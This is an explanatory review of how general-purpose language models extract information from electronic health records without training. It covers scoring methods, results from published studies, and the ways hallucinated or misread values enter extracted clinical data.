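# Hallucination and prompt sensitivity when general-purpose language models extract information from health records without training

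## How a language model is asked to read a health record, and how its answers are scored

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's digital file. According to *Are LLMs Truly Multilingual?* (2025), a study of an Italian healthcare case, it usually contains diagnoses, treatments, medications, laboratory results and clinicians' notes. Some of this is stored in tables, where a computer can look up a potassium level or a billing code directly. The rest is free text that doctors and nurses typed for one another. For example, the sizes of thyroid nodules are in the free text of ultrasound reports, and until recently someone had to read the reports to collect them for a researcher.

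Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and their successors, now do some of that reading. They are general-purpose programs that generate text in response to written instructions. Turning the free text of a record into structured facts, such as a list of diagnoses or a yes/no field, is called clinical information extraction. A general-purpose model is attractive for this work because nobody has to train it for the task. But its output may include claims that the record does not support, an error researchers call hallucination. The output may also change when someone rewords the instruction without changing its meaning, which is called prompt sensitivity. The size of either problem depends a good deal on the task and how mistakes are counted.

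### Why notes are hard to process

Here is a short invented note:

> 4 March. Pt is a 71-year-old woman admitted 1 March with severe headache. CT head showed a small subdural bleed. Warfarin stopped, vitamin K given. No seizures. Hypertension, on amlodipine. INR 1.3 today. Mother died of a stroke.

A doctor understands this at a glance. Warfarin slows clotting, vitamin K reverses it, the INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and amlodipine lowers blood pressure. But almost every sentence is hard for a program to interpret. Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024), in *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, point out that "Pt" can mean "patient" or "prothrombin time". Either meaning is plausible here, because laboratories calculate the INR from the prothrombin time. "No seizures" mentions a condition only to rule it out. The patient's mother, not the patient,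 had the stroke. The record also mentions warfarin, which the patient no longer takes.

Dates add another difficulty. The note contains its own date, an admission date and the word "today", and a field for the date of the INR needs 4 March, which appears at the other end of the text. Clinicians also copy text from one day's note to the next. If a colleague pastes this note into the entry for 5 March, the unchanged phrase "INR 1.3 today" becomes false. Real notes have these problems across pages of text, along with grammatical errors and undefined abbreviations. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) calls such notes "verbose and imprecise" and says that they contain most clinically relevant data.

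The earliest extraction systems used dictionaries of medical terms and hand-written patterns. A rule such as "ignore any disease that follows the word *no*" is easy to inspect and works well where every note follows one template, but it fails when another hospital writes "denies seizures". *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) dates the era of rules and simple statistical models to roughly 2000–2015. It dates the next era, dominated by BERT-type models that represent each word using the words around it, to 2016–2022. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* names ClinicalBERT, BioBERT and GatorTron among the medical versions. Developers typically pretrained these models on biomedical abstracts and hospital text such as intensive care records.

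After pretraining, such a model becomes useful only once a team fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on notes in which experts have marked every right answer. Fine-tuned models perform well and are still the usual comparison for zero-shot results. But *Improving large language models for clinical named entity recognition via prompt engineering* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the labelled collections as the bottleneck, because they need medical experts and take a long time to build. Each new task needs its own collection. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues give the example of a clinician who wants to know when a patient last received a painkiller. It is unlikely that anyone would label a thousand notes to answer that question.

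A generative model can hallucinate a disease that the note doesn't mention, because it writes its own answer word by word. A BERT-type tagger can't do this because it only labels words already in the note, though it may attach the wrong label or none.

### From note to stored value

In zero-shot use, the model gets only instructions, with no worked examples in the prompt and no training on the task. *Bridging the Domain Divide* (2026), which tests models on dividing notes into sections, includes a single sample line to show the output format and calls this near-zero-shot.

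A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens (words or pieces of words). Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had 2,048 tokens for the instruction, note and answer together. Most notes did not fit, so they split each one into chunks, ran the model on every chunk separately and merged the answers. For a yes/no question, they counted the patient as positive if the answer for any chunk was positive. For extraction, they combined the lists from all the chunks.

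That merging rule makes a false "yes" more likely. If a model wrongly answers "yes" on 2% of chunks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "yes" in a ten-chunk note is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Splitting a note can also put a drug and the sentence saying it was stopped in different chunks. Newer models have mostly removed the need to split notes. The ones in *Bridging the Domain Divide* take 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, enough for a whole note, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a window of up to a million tokens for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

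The prompt next gives the instruction and the schema, which lists the fields to fill and the values each field may take. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) prints a complete example, whose wording had gone through several rounds of testing. It tells the model to answer in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values, and supplies an empty structure with places for the original note, the diagnoses and the diagnostic codes. It adds "do not create new fields" and ends with the doctor's note. Hu and colleagues instead asked the model to reproduce the text as a web page with a tag around each medical concept, which preserves each concept's place in the sentence, information that a bare JSON list loses.

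The model then generates its answer one token at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Hu and colleagues set it to 0 to make the output as repeatable as possible, which was common practice with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is no longer always possible. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature.

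The model returns text, so an ordinary program called a parser extracts the values the database needs. If the schema allows a medication to be "taken", "not taken" or "unknown" and the model writes "warfarin was discontinued on admission", that answer has to be mapped to "not taken". Sivarajkumar, Kelley and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models*, did this mapping with a step they call a resolver. For this stage, Chen, He and colleagues recommend reporting the parsing success rate, which is the share of outputs that pass the format check, and the field completeness rate, which is the share of required fields with a valid entry. In the workflow they sketch, a human reviews outputs that fail a check or carry low confidence, and the rest go into the database.

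None of this shows that a value is true. If the model puts "atrial fibrillation" in the diagnosis field for the invented patient, the JSON is well formed and the field is complete whether or not that diagnosis is in the record.

### Extracting and predicting

The tasks so far involve extracting what a note says. Researchers also ask language models to predict outcomes from a record, such as whether a patient will die in hospital or return within a month. Both kinds of task can take the same form, and Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues pose "does the patient have asthma?" and "will the patient die during this stay?" as yes/no questions. A person can answer the asthma question by reading the discharge summary, but has to wait to find out whether the patient dies.

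A mistake means something different in extraction than in prediction. An extracted diagnosis with no basis in the note is wrong, and a reviewer can show this from that one record. A predicted 30% risk of death for a patient who goes home well is neither a hallucination nor clearly an error. Reviewers can judge the accuracy of such estimates only across a group of patients. But if the model justifies its 30% with a heart attack the patient never had, that justification is a hallucination in the ordinary sense. Some extraction tasks also involve more judgement. In a 2008 challenge on obesity and related diseases, the labels are based on an intuitive reading of the entire discharge summary, so the summary need not mention the disease explicitly.

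Researchers often use the same few public datasets. The i2b2 challenges and their successors, the n2c2 challenges, are shared tasks on de-identified clinical notes labeled by people. The 2010 i2b2 challenge, which covers medical problems, tests and treatments, is the standard one for concept recognition. MIMIC-III contains de-identified tables and notes from more than 40,000 patients treated in intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. It is commonly used for outcome prediction.

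### Four kinds of error

Concept recognition means finding the words in a note that name a problem, treatment, test or drug, and labelling each by type. The invented note has ten: severe headache, CT head, small subdural bleed, warfarin, vitamin K, seizures, hypertension, amlodipine, INR and stroke. The seizures and the mother's stroke count because the task is only to find what the text mentions. The 2010 challenge has a separate task for deciding whether the patient has the condition.

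If the model returns "atrial fibrillation", that is a hallucination, because the note does not mention it, though the guess is plausible since the condition is a common reason for taking warfarin. If the model leaves out amlodipine, which is in the note, that is an omission. If it returns "subdural bleed" without "small", it has found the right concept but marked the wrong boundary. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had trouble with boundaries, for instance over whether "another large" belongs to the concept in "another large stroke". If the model finds the INR but calls it a treatment, it has given the wrong label.

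The same note can yield a less obvious hallucination. If a database has a yes/no field for seizures, the answer "yes" is fabricated, even though the word "seizures" appears in the note.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score an output by comparing it with a reference standard, the labels that human readers gave the same notes. Human readers sometimes disagree with each other, and Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce.

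Precision, which medical papers often call positive predictive value, is the share of returned items that are right. Recall, often called sensitivity, is the share of true items that the model returned. A model can score well on one and poorly on the other. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used open models to repeat a chart review of 10,659 hospital patients in Calgary. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, found nearly every condition, with a mean recall of 0.97, but its precision was 0.4, so most of its positive findings were wrong.

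F1 folds the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the model returns eight items for the note with ten true concepts, and six are right, precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.90/1.35 = 0.67. The two wrong items are "subdural bleed", which is missing the word "small", and a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. Both lower the scores equally. A researcher counting bleeds would barely notice the missing adjective, but the false diagnosis could put the patient in the wrong study or, worse, mislead a doctor.

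F1 does not reflect this difference. It equals twice the number of right items divided by the sum of returned items and true items, here 12/18, regardless of how the other two items went wrong.

The same output can score very differently depending on the matching rule. Under exact match, an item is correct only if its words and type agree completely with the reference standard. Under relaxed match, the type must still agree, but the words need only overlap. In Hu and colleagues' test on synthetic discharge summaries, GPT-4 with only a basic prompt scored an F1 of 0.514 by exact match and 0.804 by relaxed match.

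The table applies both rules to four imaginary outputs for the invented note. Each has eight items, six of them exactly right.

| The two remaining items | Exact F1 | Relaxed F1 | Hallucinated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong boundaries | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0 of 8 |
| One wrong boundary, one hallucination | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1 of 8 |
| Two wrong labels | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 of 8 |
| Two hallucinations | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 of 8 |

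Relaxed match separates boundary errors from other errors, but it doesn't distinguish wrong labels from invented items, and a wrong label can be reasonable. For example, Hu and colleagues report that GPT models often marked "a blood sugar level of 40" as a medical problem, which makes clinical sense but counts as an error under the challenge's definitions. Neither version of F1 can therefore serve as a hallucination rate. Calculating that rate requires checking whether the note supports each wrong item, and many published evaluations do not go beyond F1.

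### Scoring predictions

The usual score for predictions is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a model assigns risks of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who died, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three who lived. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who lived. The model gives the higher risk to the patient who died in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving all five risks leaves the AUROC at 0.83, although at least one of the two sets of risks must be badly off. Calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, must therefore be tested separately.

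A ranking requires a graded score, but a language model asked for "yes" or "no" returns only a word. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues therefore used the scores the model assigned to the possible answers when it generated its first token. This works with open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. With a commercial model, it works only if the vendor makes those scores available, and GPT-6 Astra returns no token probabilities. A researcher can still ask GPT-6 Astra to write a percentage, but that is a different measurement, and results from the two methods are not strictly comparable.

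### Which models the numbers describe

GPT-3.5 was released to the public in ChatGPT in November 2022, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Much of the research on zero-shot extraction uses these two models, which are now outdated. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, then GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 between March and July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. A week later it added configurations of its GPT-6 models for clinical questions.

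OpenAI also shuts down old versions of its models. Hu and colleagues named the exact GPT-4 version they tested, gpt-4-0314, so that others could repeat the work. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, that version shut down on 26 March 2026, and the end date for the standard gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 was 23 October. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release, and GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

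Medical research has not kept up with new model releases. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 PubMed records from January 2023 to June 2026 and, where a record named a model, measured the time from that model's release to the study's publication. The average rose from about four months to about eighteen. Some of the rise is arithmetic, since a discontinued model keeps getting older regardless of what researchers do. Researchers did move to newer systems, but by the paper's estimate the move offset only 56% of the drift. For records that name GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT, the median lag is two years.

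*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports a similar result for medicine, law, education, coding and science combined, measuring the gap with a general index of model capability instead of calendar time. The median paper tested a model well below the best one available at the time, and the gap is growing. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers give the evaluation date, so much of this result relies on estimated dates. Among papers that do give the date, the gap is about a third as large. Gringras and Salahshoor say they don't know whether any particular finding would change with a newer model.

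Besides their age, the older figures call for caution because few studies use data from real patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies of language models up to September 2025, of which only 1,048 used such data. Newer releases also may not repair the faults of earlier ones. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* grouped open models by release period and found that later groups generally scored higher on average, but scores varied widely within each period. It advises hospitals to freeze the model version they have tested on their own reports, and to test again before any upgrade.

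## How well models recognise clinical concepts without training

Early attempts to use GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5, on biomedical text did not produce competitive results. Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, did much better with clinical notes. Data agreements did not allow them to send notes from collections such as i2b2 to OpenAI's servers, so two of the authors labelled new snippets from notes at four hospitals affiliated with the University of Minnesota, 105 for each task.

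In one task GPT-3 had to list every medication in a snippet and mark it as active, discontinued or neither. With no examples in the prompt, it found 87% of the medications, at a precision of 0.83. ScispaCy, a ready-made tool for finding biomedical terms, found 73% at a precision of 0.67. Adding one worked example raised GPT-3's precision to 0.92, largely because the model stopped listing non-medications such as procedures. GPT-3 also tended to give an answer even when nothing matched the request. When asked for discontinued medications in a snippet that had none, it usually listed active ones.

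Another task was to mark the words that name a treatment in abstracts of clinical trials. GPT-3 had an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a BERT-type model trained on 4,800 labelled abstracts. The authors also checked whether the output gave the right treatment groups for 20 of the trials, which is closer to what a reader wants to know. GPT-3 got 17 right and the trained model 7, even though the authors assumed that the trained model's answers would be split into groups perfectly. Many of GPT-3's errors on the first measure came from details of the labelling scheme, such as whether to include a dosing schedule. Similarly, in the hospital notes it answered "X weeks" where the annotators had marked "for X weeks".

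GPT-3 beat a trained model on dosages and frequencies, but the comparison was weak because that model had learned from only ten annotated notes. The systematic review *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (2026) describes a test by Lehman and colleagues on three clinical tasks in which a fine-tuned clinical model beat the much larger GPT-3.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the standard task

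Hu and colleagues tested the next two generations on two datasets that contain no identifiable patients. The first, MTSamples, consists of 163 synthetic discharge summaries labelled by the rules of the 2010 i2b2 challenge. The second consists of 91 reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), in which the models had to find investigations, procedures, nervous-system adverse events and other adverse events. The models returned tagged web pages, which convert easily into word-by-word labels, so the researchers could grade them with the 2010 challenge's scoring script.

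The researchers built the prompt in four layers. The first described the task and the tags. The second added definitions and grammar rules from the guidelines for human annotators, such as counting only complete noun phrases and adjective phrases. The third corrected errors the models had made on the training notes, for example by telling them not to mark consultations as tests. The last added one or five labelled examples, so the prompt was no longer zero-shot. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a BERT-type model for clinical text, on the training notes, which in MTSamples contain about 800 labelled concepts.

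| F1 score | MTSamples, exact | MTSamples, relaxed | VAERS, exact | VAERS, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, task and format only | 0.393 | 0.634 | 0.227 | 0.288 |
| GPT-3.5, with rules and corrections | 0.436 | 0.719 | 0.331 | 0.431 |
| GPT-3.5, with five examples as well | 0.493 | 0.794 | 0.474 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4, task and format only | 0.514 | 0.804 | 0.408 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4, with rules and corrections | 0.526 | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.686 |
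| GPT-4, with five examples as well | 0.593 | 0.861 | 0.542 | 0.736 |
| BioClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.785 | 0.901 | 0.668 | 0.802 |

By relaxed match, GPT-4 with the written rules came within 0.07 of the fine-tuned model's score on MTSamples. It found slightly more of the true concepts (recall 0.908 against 0.887), but its precision was lower (0.777 against 0.915). GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt had a precision of 0.794 but missed nearly half of the true concepts (recall 0.528). Adding only the annotation guidelines raised its recall to 0.680.

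The fine-tuned model scored far higher than both by exact match. Much of the difference comes from conventions about where a concept begins and ends. For example, only the annotation guidelines determine whether "the" is part of the concept in "the study drug", and the basic prompt didn't include them. BioClinicalBERT had learned such conventions from hundreds of labelled concepts.

But giving GPT-4 rules barely helped with boundaries. The guidelines and corrections together raised its exact score by 0.012 and its relaxed score by 0.034, so the gap between the two scores grew slightly. Five labelled examples then added 0.067 to the exact score. Examples seem to help a model place boundaries more than rules do, although the MTSamples test set has only 284 concepts and some of these differences may be due to chance.

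### Missing rules and misreadings

Some errors come from a rule the model was never told, and others from misunderstanding the note. Hu and colleagues examined random samples of 20 sentences with errors. On MTSamples, both models mainly misjudged where a concept begins and ends. Marking consultations as tests, or abnormal laboratory values as problems, also came from missing rules.

The VAERS errors are harder to categorise. GPT-4 often chose the wrong type under a scheme that required it to separate nervous-system events from other adverse events. That takes some medical judgement, but the human annotators also agreed with one another less on this dataset than on MTSamples (average F1 of 0.77 against 0.86). GPT-3.5 mainly failed by omitting items. With the basic prompt, its relaxed recall was 0.187 and its precision 0.626, so it returned only about three items for every ten in the reference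 standard, a shortfall that no boundary rule explains.

Stating the missing rule and checking whether the error goes away can help tell the two kinds of error apart. A different team, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), did this in *Zero-Shot Information Extraction from Radiological Reports Using ChatGPT*, using 847 Chinese CT reports on lung cancer patients and an 11-question form. ChatGPT had answered "yes" to spiculation, meaning spikes around the edge of a tumour, whenever a report mentioned a "streaky shadow". When the team added a line saying that a streaky shadow is not spiculation, precision on that question rose from 0.726 to 0.989, so the model had only lacked a definition. F1 was then 0.978, slightly above the 0.963 of the team's own BERT-based system.

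Other errors remained with the new prompt, and some got worse. The reports often describe hilar lymph nodes, which lie where the airways enter the lung, as "mediastinal group 10" nodes. The new prompt explained this, but ChatGPT still confused the two groups. It also began to miss mediastinal nodes when a report listed them together with hilar ones, and recall for enlarged mediastinal nodes fell from 0.923 to 0.778. The new prompt also stated that a tumour is either solid, ground-glass (hazy on the scan) or mixed. More of ChatGPT's answers then followed this rule, but usually because it answered "yes" to solid and "no" to the other two. Its recall for mixed tumours fell from 0.591 to 0.309.

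Cancer staging follows official rules that a model may have seen in training. In *A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the pathology reports of 774 lung cancer patients. The model had to return the tissue type, the overall stage, a category for the lymph nodes and a category for the tumour based on features such as its size. The prompt named the staging manual and included one worked example of staging, so the test was not strictly zero-shot. Accuracy was 0.99 for tissue type, 0.91 for lymph nodes, 0.87 for the tumour category and 0.76 for the overall stage. These figures exclude the 3–6% of reports for which the model gave no usable answer.

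In most of the tumour category errors, the model extracted the correct fact but applied a wrong rule to it. For one report, it correctly gave the tumour's size as 10 cm but put it in category T2, although any tumour above 7 cm is at least T3. It often based the lymph node category on how many nodes contained cancer, whereas the manual bases it on where those nodes are. Of 56 stage II cancers that the model put in stage III, 22 were misclassified because of an earlier error in the tumour or node category and 34 because of a wrong rule for combining the categories.

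Some errors were real misreadings. One report described two tumours, 2.1 cm and 6.6 cm across, in different lobes of the lung. The model based its answer on only the smaller one, so it classified the patient as T2a instead of T4, a much more advanced category.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a BERT-type tagger, which averaged 0.76 across the four fields, compared with 0.89 for GPT-3.5. They trained the tagger on only 78 reports, which medical professionals had spent a few weeks annotating full-time. GPT-4 Turbo, which came out late in the study, improved on GPT-3.5 by more than 5%.

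Newer models may still apply such rules unreliably. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (2026) used GPT-5 to look for errors in giving epinephrine. In preliminary experiments, the model was frequently inconsistent or wrong when it reasoned about the thresholds in medical guidelines. So the developers restricted it to extracting stated facts, such as the patient's weight and the dose, and wrote ordinary code to apply the thresholds. The same approach would have avoided the error with Huang and colleagues' 10 cm tumour, because the model extracted the size correctly.

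### Reports and symptoms in 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models that a hospital can download and run on its own computers. The models extracted fields such as tumour grade and the severity of brain atrophy from about 4,000 pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. On melanoma reports, the best model scored 0.81, while human raters agreed with each other at 0.76. The corresponding figures were 0.85 and 0.88 for brain scans in neurodegenerative disease, and 0.76 and 0.78 for Czech reports on sarcoma, a cancer of connective tissue.

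These scores are weak evidence that the models read reports as well as experts do. The researchers scored the models against the labels the raters had agreed on, but scored the raters against each other before the raters had resolved their disagreements. Each top score is also the best of 90 combinations of model and prompt, chosen on the same reports that produced the score. The zero-shot prompt came first in only 6 of 105 comparisons. The most successful alternative broke the form into smaller questions and improved on zero-shot by about 13%.

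Model size made little difference above 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With the best prompt for each, models with 4 to 40 billion parameters averaged 0.77 and those with more than 150 billion averaged 0.78, while models below 4 billion averaged 0.57. Models specialised for medicine averaged 0.73, so the extra medical training did not give them an advantage here.

Small models can still do well on a narrow task. In *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on finding six symptoms, including diarrhoea, fever and rash, in 1,000 short complaints from outpatient records in Wuhan. Average F1 ranged from 0.00 to 0.89 depending on the model and prompt. Qwen3-8B scored highest, and Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, reached 0.85 without examples.

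Llama 3.1 8B, which is as large as the best-scoring model, never scored above 0.40. Its average of recall and specificity (the share of patients without a symptom whom it left unmarked) was about 0.9, so it usually found the symptoms but also reported them for many patients who did not have them. Two versions of the older Llama 2 adapted for Chinese scored zero. The parser treated any unreadable answer as "no symptoms", so those models may have failed at the output format rather than at reading the records.

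GPT-5 has also done well with facts that a record states indirectly. *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared how well seven OpenAI models found problems such as food insecurity in discharge summaries and progress notes, and GPT-5 and o4-mini performed best. A rule-based system that experts had refined over several rounds had high precision for the broad categories but missed many cases. For example, its word lists did not cover "patient needs WIC", which refers to an American food-assistance programme. The GPT models correctly recognised this as a sign of food insecurity.

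### Where fine-tuned models still lead

Fine-tuned models lost their advantage early on fields with a plain meaning. In 2023, ChatGPT already matched the BERT-based system of Hu, Liu and colleagues at extracting the longest diameter of a tumour, with an F1 of 0.980 against 0.978. Fine-tuned models have kept their lead longest where the labelling scheme is detailed.

*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned models. It compares them on published case reports, using 113 categories that separate, for example, a finding in the patient from one in somebody else, and a definite finding from a suspected one. The best of nine open models reached a relaxed F1 of 0.337 without training, while two fine-tuned BERT-type models scored 0.836 and 0.841. The text also has about 35 labelled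 mentions per sentence, and a zero-shot model has to infer the annotators' habits from the instructions and a list of labels.

Han and colleagues also forced the models to produce valid JSON with only permitted labels. This changed relaxed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008 for seven of the nine models, so formatting explains little of the low scores.

GPT-5 comes closer to fine-tuned models on a simpler scheme. In *Clinical named entity recognition in the Portuguese language*, De Almeida, da Silva and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 clinical notes with 12 broad categories, such as disorders, procedures and drugs. With an example in the prompt and reasoning time set to medium, GPT-5 scored an F1 of 0.691, up from 0.533 for GPT-4.1. The best fine-tuned model, mmBERT, a multilingual BERT-type model, scored 0.765, but five of the nine fine-tuned models scored below GPT-5. The comparison somewhat favours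 the fine-tuned models, because the paper reports each one at the decision threshold that gave its highest F1. However, mmBERT runs on a desktop computer, while GPT-5 at this setting took almost two minutes per response and cost $84 per thousand responses.

*Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025) reports similar results for research articles, which are tidier than patient records. GPT-5 found chemical names with a zero-shot F1 of 0.886, against 0.950 for the best trained system. For diseases, its F1 was 0.691 even with five examples, against 0.909. Part of the difference may be that a chemical usually has a fixed name, whereas a disease can be a long phrase with several defensible boundaries. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is the newest commercial model in any of these comparisons, so the gap may well be smaller for the models hospitals can buy now.

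Some of the fine-tuned model's measured lead comes from the reference standard. *Understanding Tradeoffs in Clinical Text Extraction* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with a fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT on 89 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. The fine-tuned model scored higher by exact match (0.201 to 0.125) and by a looser match on spelling (0.608 to 0.236). But nobody had labelled the summaries. The reference diagnoses, procedures and medications came instead from the hospital's coding and prescription tables, which can include items that the summary never mentions.

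BioClinicalBERT also chose its answers from fixed lists of names taken from those tables, while GPT-4o-mini had to produce the same wording without a list. When another language model judged whether the answers matched the expected ones in meaning, GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot F1 was 0.447 on a separate set of 84 summaries. The researchers did not run that judge on the fine-tuned model, so it is unclear how much of its lead would remain under this scoring.

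The strongest fine-tuned systems are now often larger language models rather than BERT-type models. Han and colleagues also fine-tuned their nine open models, three of which are specialised for medicine. All eight with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT-type models, with relaxed F1 scores of 0.882 to 0.914, but only when the researchers allowed long enough outputs, because a shorter limit cut off some of the lists. In *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries* (2026), which covered symptoms, hospital stays and remissions, fine-tuning improved every language model, and the best of them generally beat a fine-tuned clinical BERT.

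For small models, much of the gain from training can be in precision. In *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* (2026), Gemma-3-4B initially had a recall of 0.932 on radiology reports but a precision of only 0.543, because it reported too many fractures. Fine-tuning raised its precision to 0.929 and lowered its recall to 0.893.

Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends partly on how many labelled notes a team can get. Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*, tested whether models could tell from clinical notes if epilepsy patients had been free of seizures since their last visit or within the past year. A BERT-type model fine-tuned on 700 notes was right for 84% of the test notes. Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, was right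 for 74% with the best of four zero-shot prompts. It did no better with two of the other prompts than always giving the most common answer, and it did worse than that with the fourth.

The researchers then trained the BERT-type model on fewer notes. With 140 or fewer, it did worse than Llama 2, and it needed 420 to do significantly better. Its lead also depended on who wrote the notes. All its training notes came from epilepsy specialists, and on notes by other neurologists its accuracy fell to 67%, while Llama 2 stayed at 76%. On notes by doctors outside neurology, both models were right only about half the time.

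## How unsupported facts enter the extracted data

In the example of the woman with a subdural bleed, the model hallucinates twice. It invents atrial fibrillation, and it answers "yes" for seizures because it misreads "no seizures". Some researchers count only inventions as hallucinations. Other errors begin before the model reads anything, when the software around it drops part of the record.

### From a short note to a wrong value

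Some unsupported facts arise because the schema has no option for missing information. Suppose a note reads "Retired miner, 67, cough for three weeks, chest X-ray clear", and the schema has a smoking field that accepts only "current", "former" or "never". The note doesn't mention smoking, so every permitted value is unsupported, and software that blocks all other answers forces the model to invent a fact. Adding "not stated" as a separate value from "never" gives the model a correct option, but it may still guess, as GPT-3 did in Agrawal and colleagues' test on discontinued drugs.

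The program that processes a model's output can also add an unsupported value. Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, used four small commercial models to extract features of breast tumours from 532 pathology reports. If a model's output lacked a field, the program entered "not reported", as if the pathology report had not given the information. The researchers had the right answers, so they could score these cases as errors. A hospital running the same program on new reports could not tell from "not reported" whether the model or the report had left the information out.

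Models also add facts that usually accompany those in the note. From "Woman, 82, broke her hip in a fall at home, surgery tomorrow", a model might list osteoporosis among the patient's conditions. Many older people who break a hip do have osteoporosis, so the guess may be true. But nobody has recorded it, and a researcher counting diagnosed cases would include some cases that the model only inferred. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports many inventions like this. In one summary, GPT-4 added follow-up appointments with rheumatology and neurology that weren't in the doctor's note. The invented follow-up instructions were often appropriate for the patient, which makes them hard to spot.

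In other cases the fact is in the note but belongs to another person or another time. For example, a note might say "Father had a heart attack at 50. Treated for depression in 2009, well since," and the model might list heart attack and depression as the patient's current conditions. Searching the note for the two terms wouldn't catch the error, because both are there. Williams and colleagues found two summaries in which GPT-4 gave an interim plan as the final one. In one of these, the plan was to follow up laboratory results and psychiatric recommendations, although the doctors had since decided that the patient was safe to go home.

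Models also misread negation. In "No fever, cough or chest pain", the "no" covers all three symptoms, and a model that applies it only to the first will return "cough: yes". In one emergency summary, GPT-4 reported a negative HINTS exam as positive. This exam is a set of eye-movement tests that helps doctors tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem in a dizzy patient. GPT-4 also made the opposite error, reporting an abnormal CT scan of the pelvis as normal.

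A model can also return a false value despite reading its input correctly, if the input leaves out part of the record. For example, a record might contain the entry "2019: allergic to penicillin, rash" and, many pages later, "2023: allergy test negative, penicillin safe". If the model receives only the first entry, "penicillin allergy: yes" matches its input but is false according to the full record. Whether a study counts this as a hallucination depends on whether its reviewers compare the output with the whole record or only with the part the model received.

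Hospital software may leave out much of a patient's record when summarising it. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on Epic IP Insights, a tool built into EHR software that summarises inpatient records. Across seven hospitals, the tool used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each summary. The unused notes could easily include a correction like the negative allergy test. But many may have been repetitive or irrelevant, so this figure alone does not show that the summaries lacked anything important.

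Research data have gaps because hospitals remove names and other identifying details before sharing notes. *Understanding contraceptive switching rationales from real world clinical notes* (Miao, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found that this process had deleted some contraceptive brands, such as Camila and Heather, because they look like patients' names. When Williams and colleagues used notes from the same database at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), GPT-4's most common hallucination was to invent text for redacted passages. In the most serious case, it wrote that the patient had vertigo, probably due to a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was a migraine.

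### How studies count inventions and misreadings

Williams and colleagues call an error a hallucination only if the correct value is absent from the note. If the correct value is there and the summary contradicts it, they call the error an inaccuracy. So the invented rheumatology appointment is a hallucination, while the false HINTS result is an inaccuracy.

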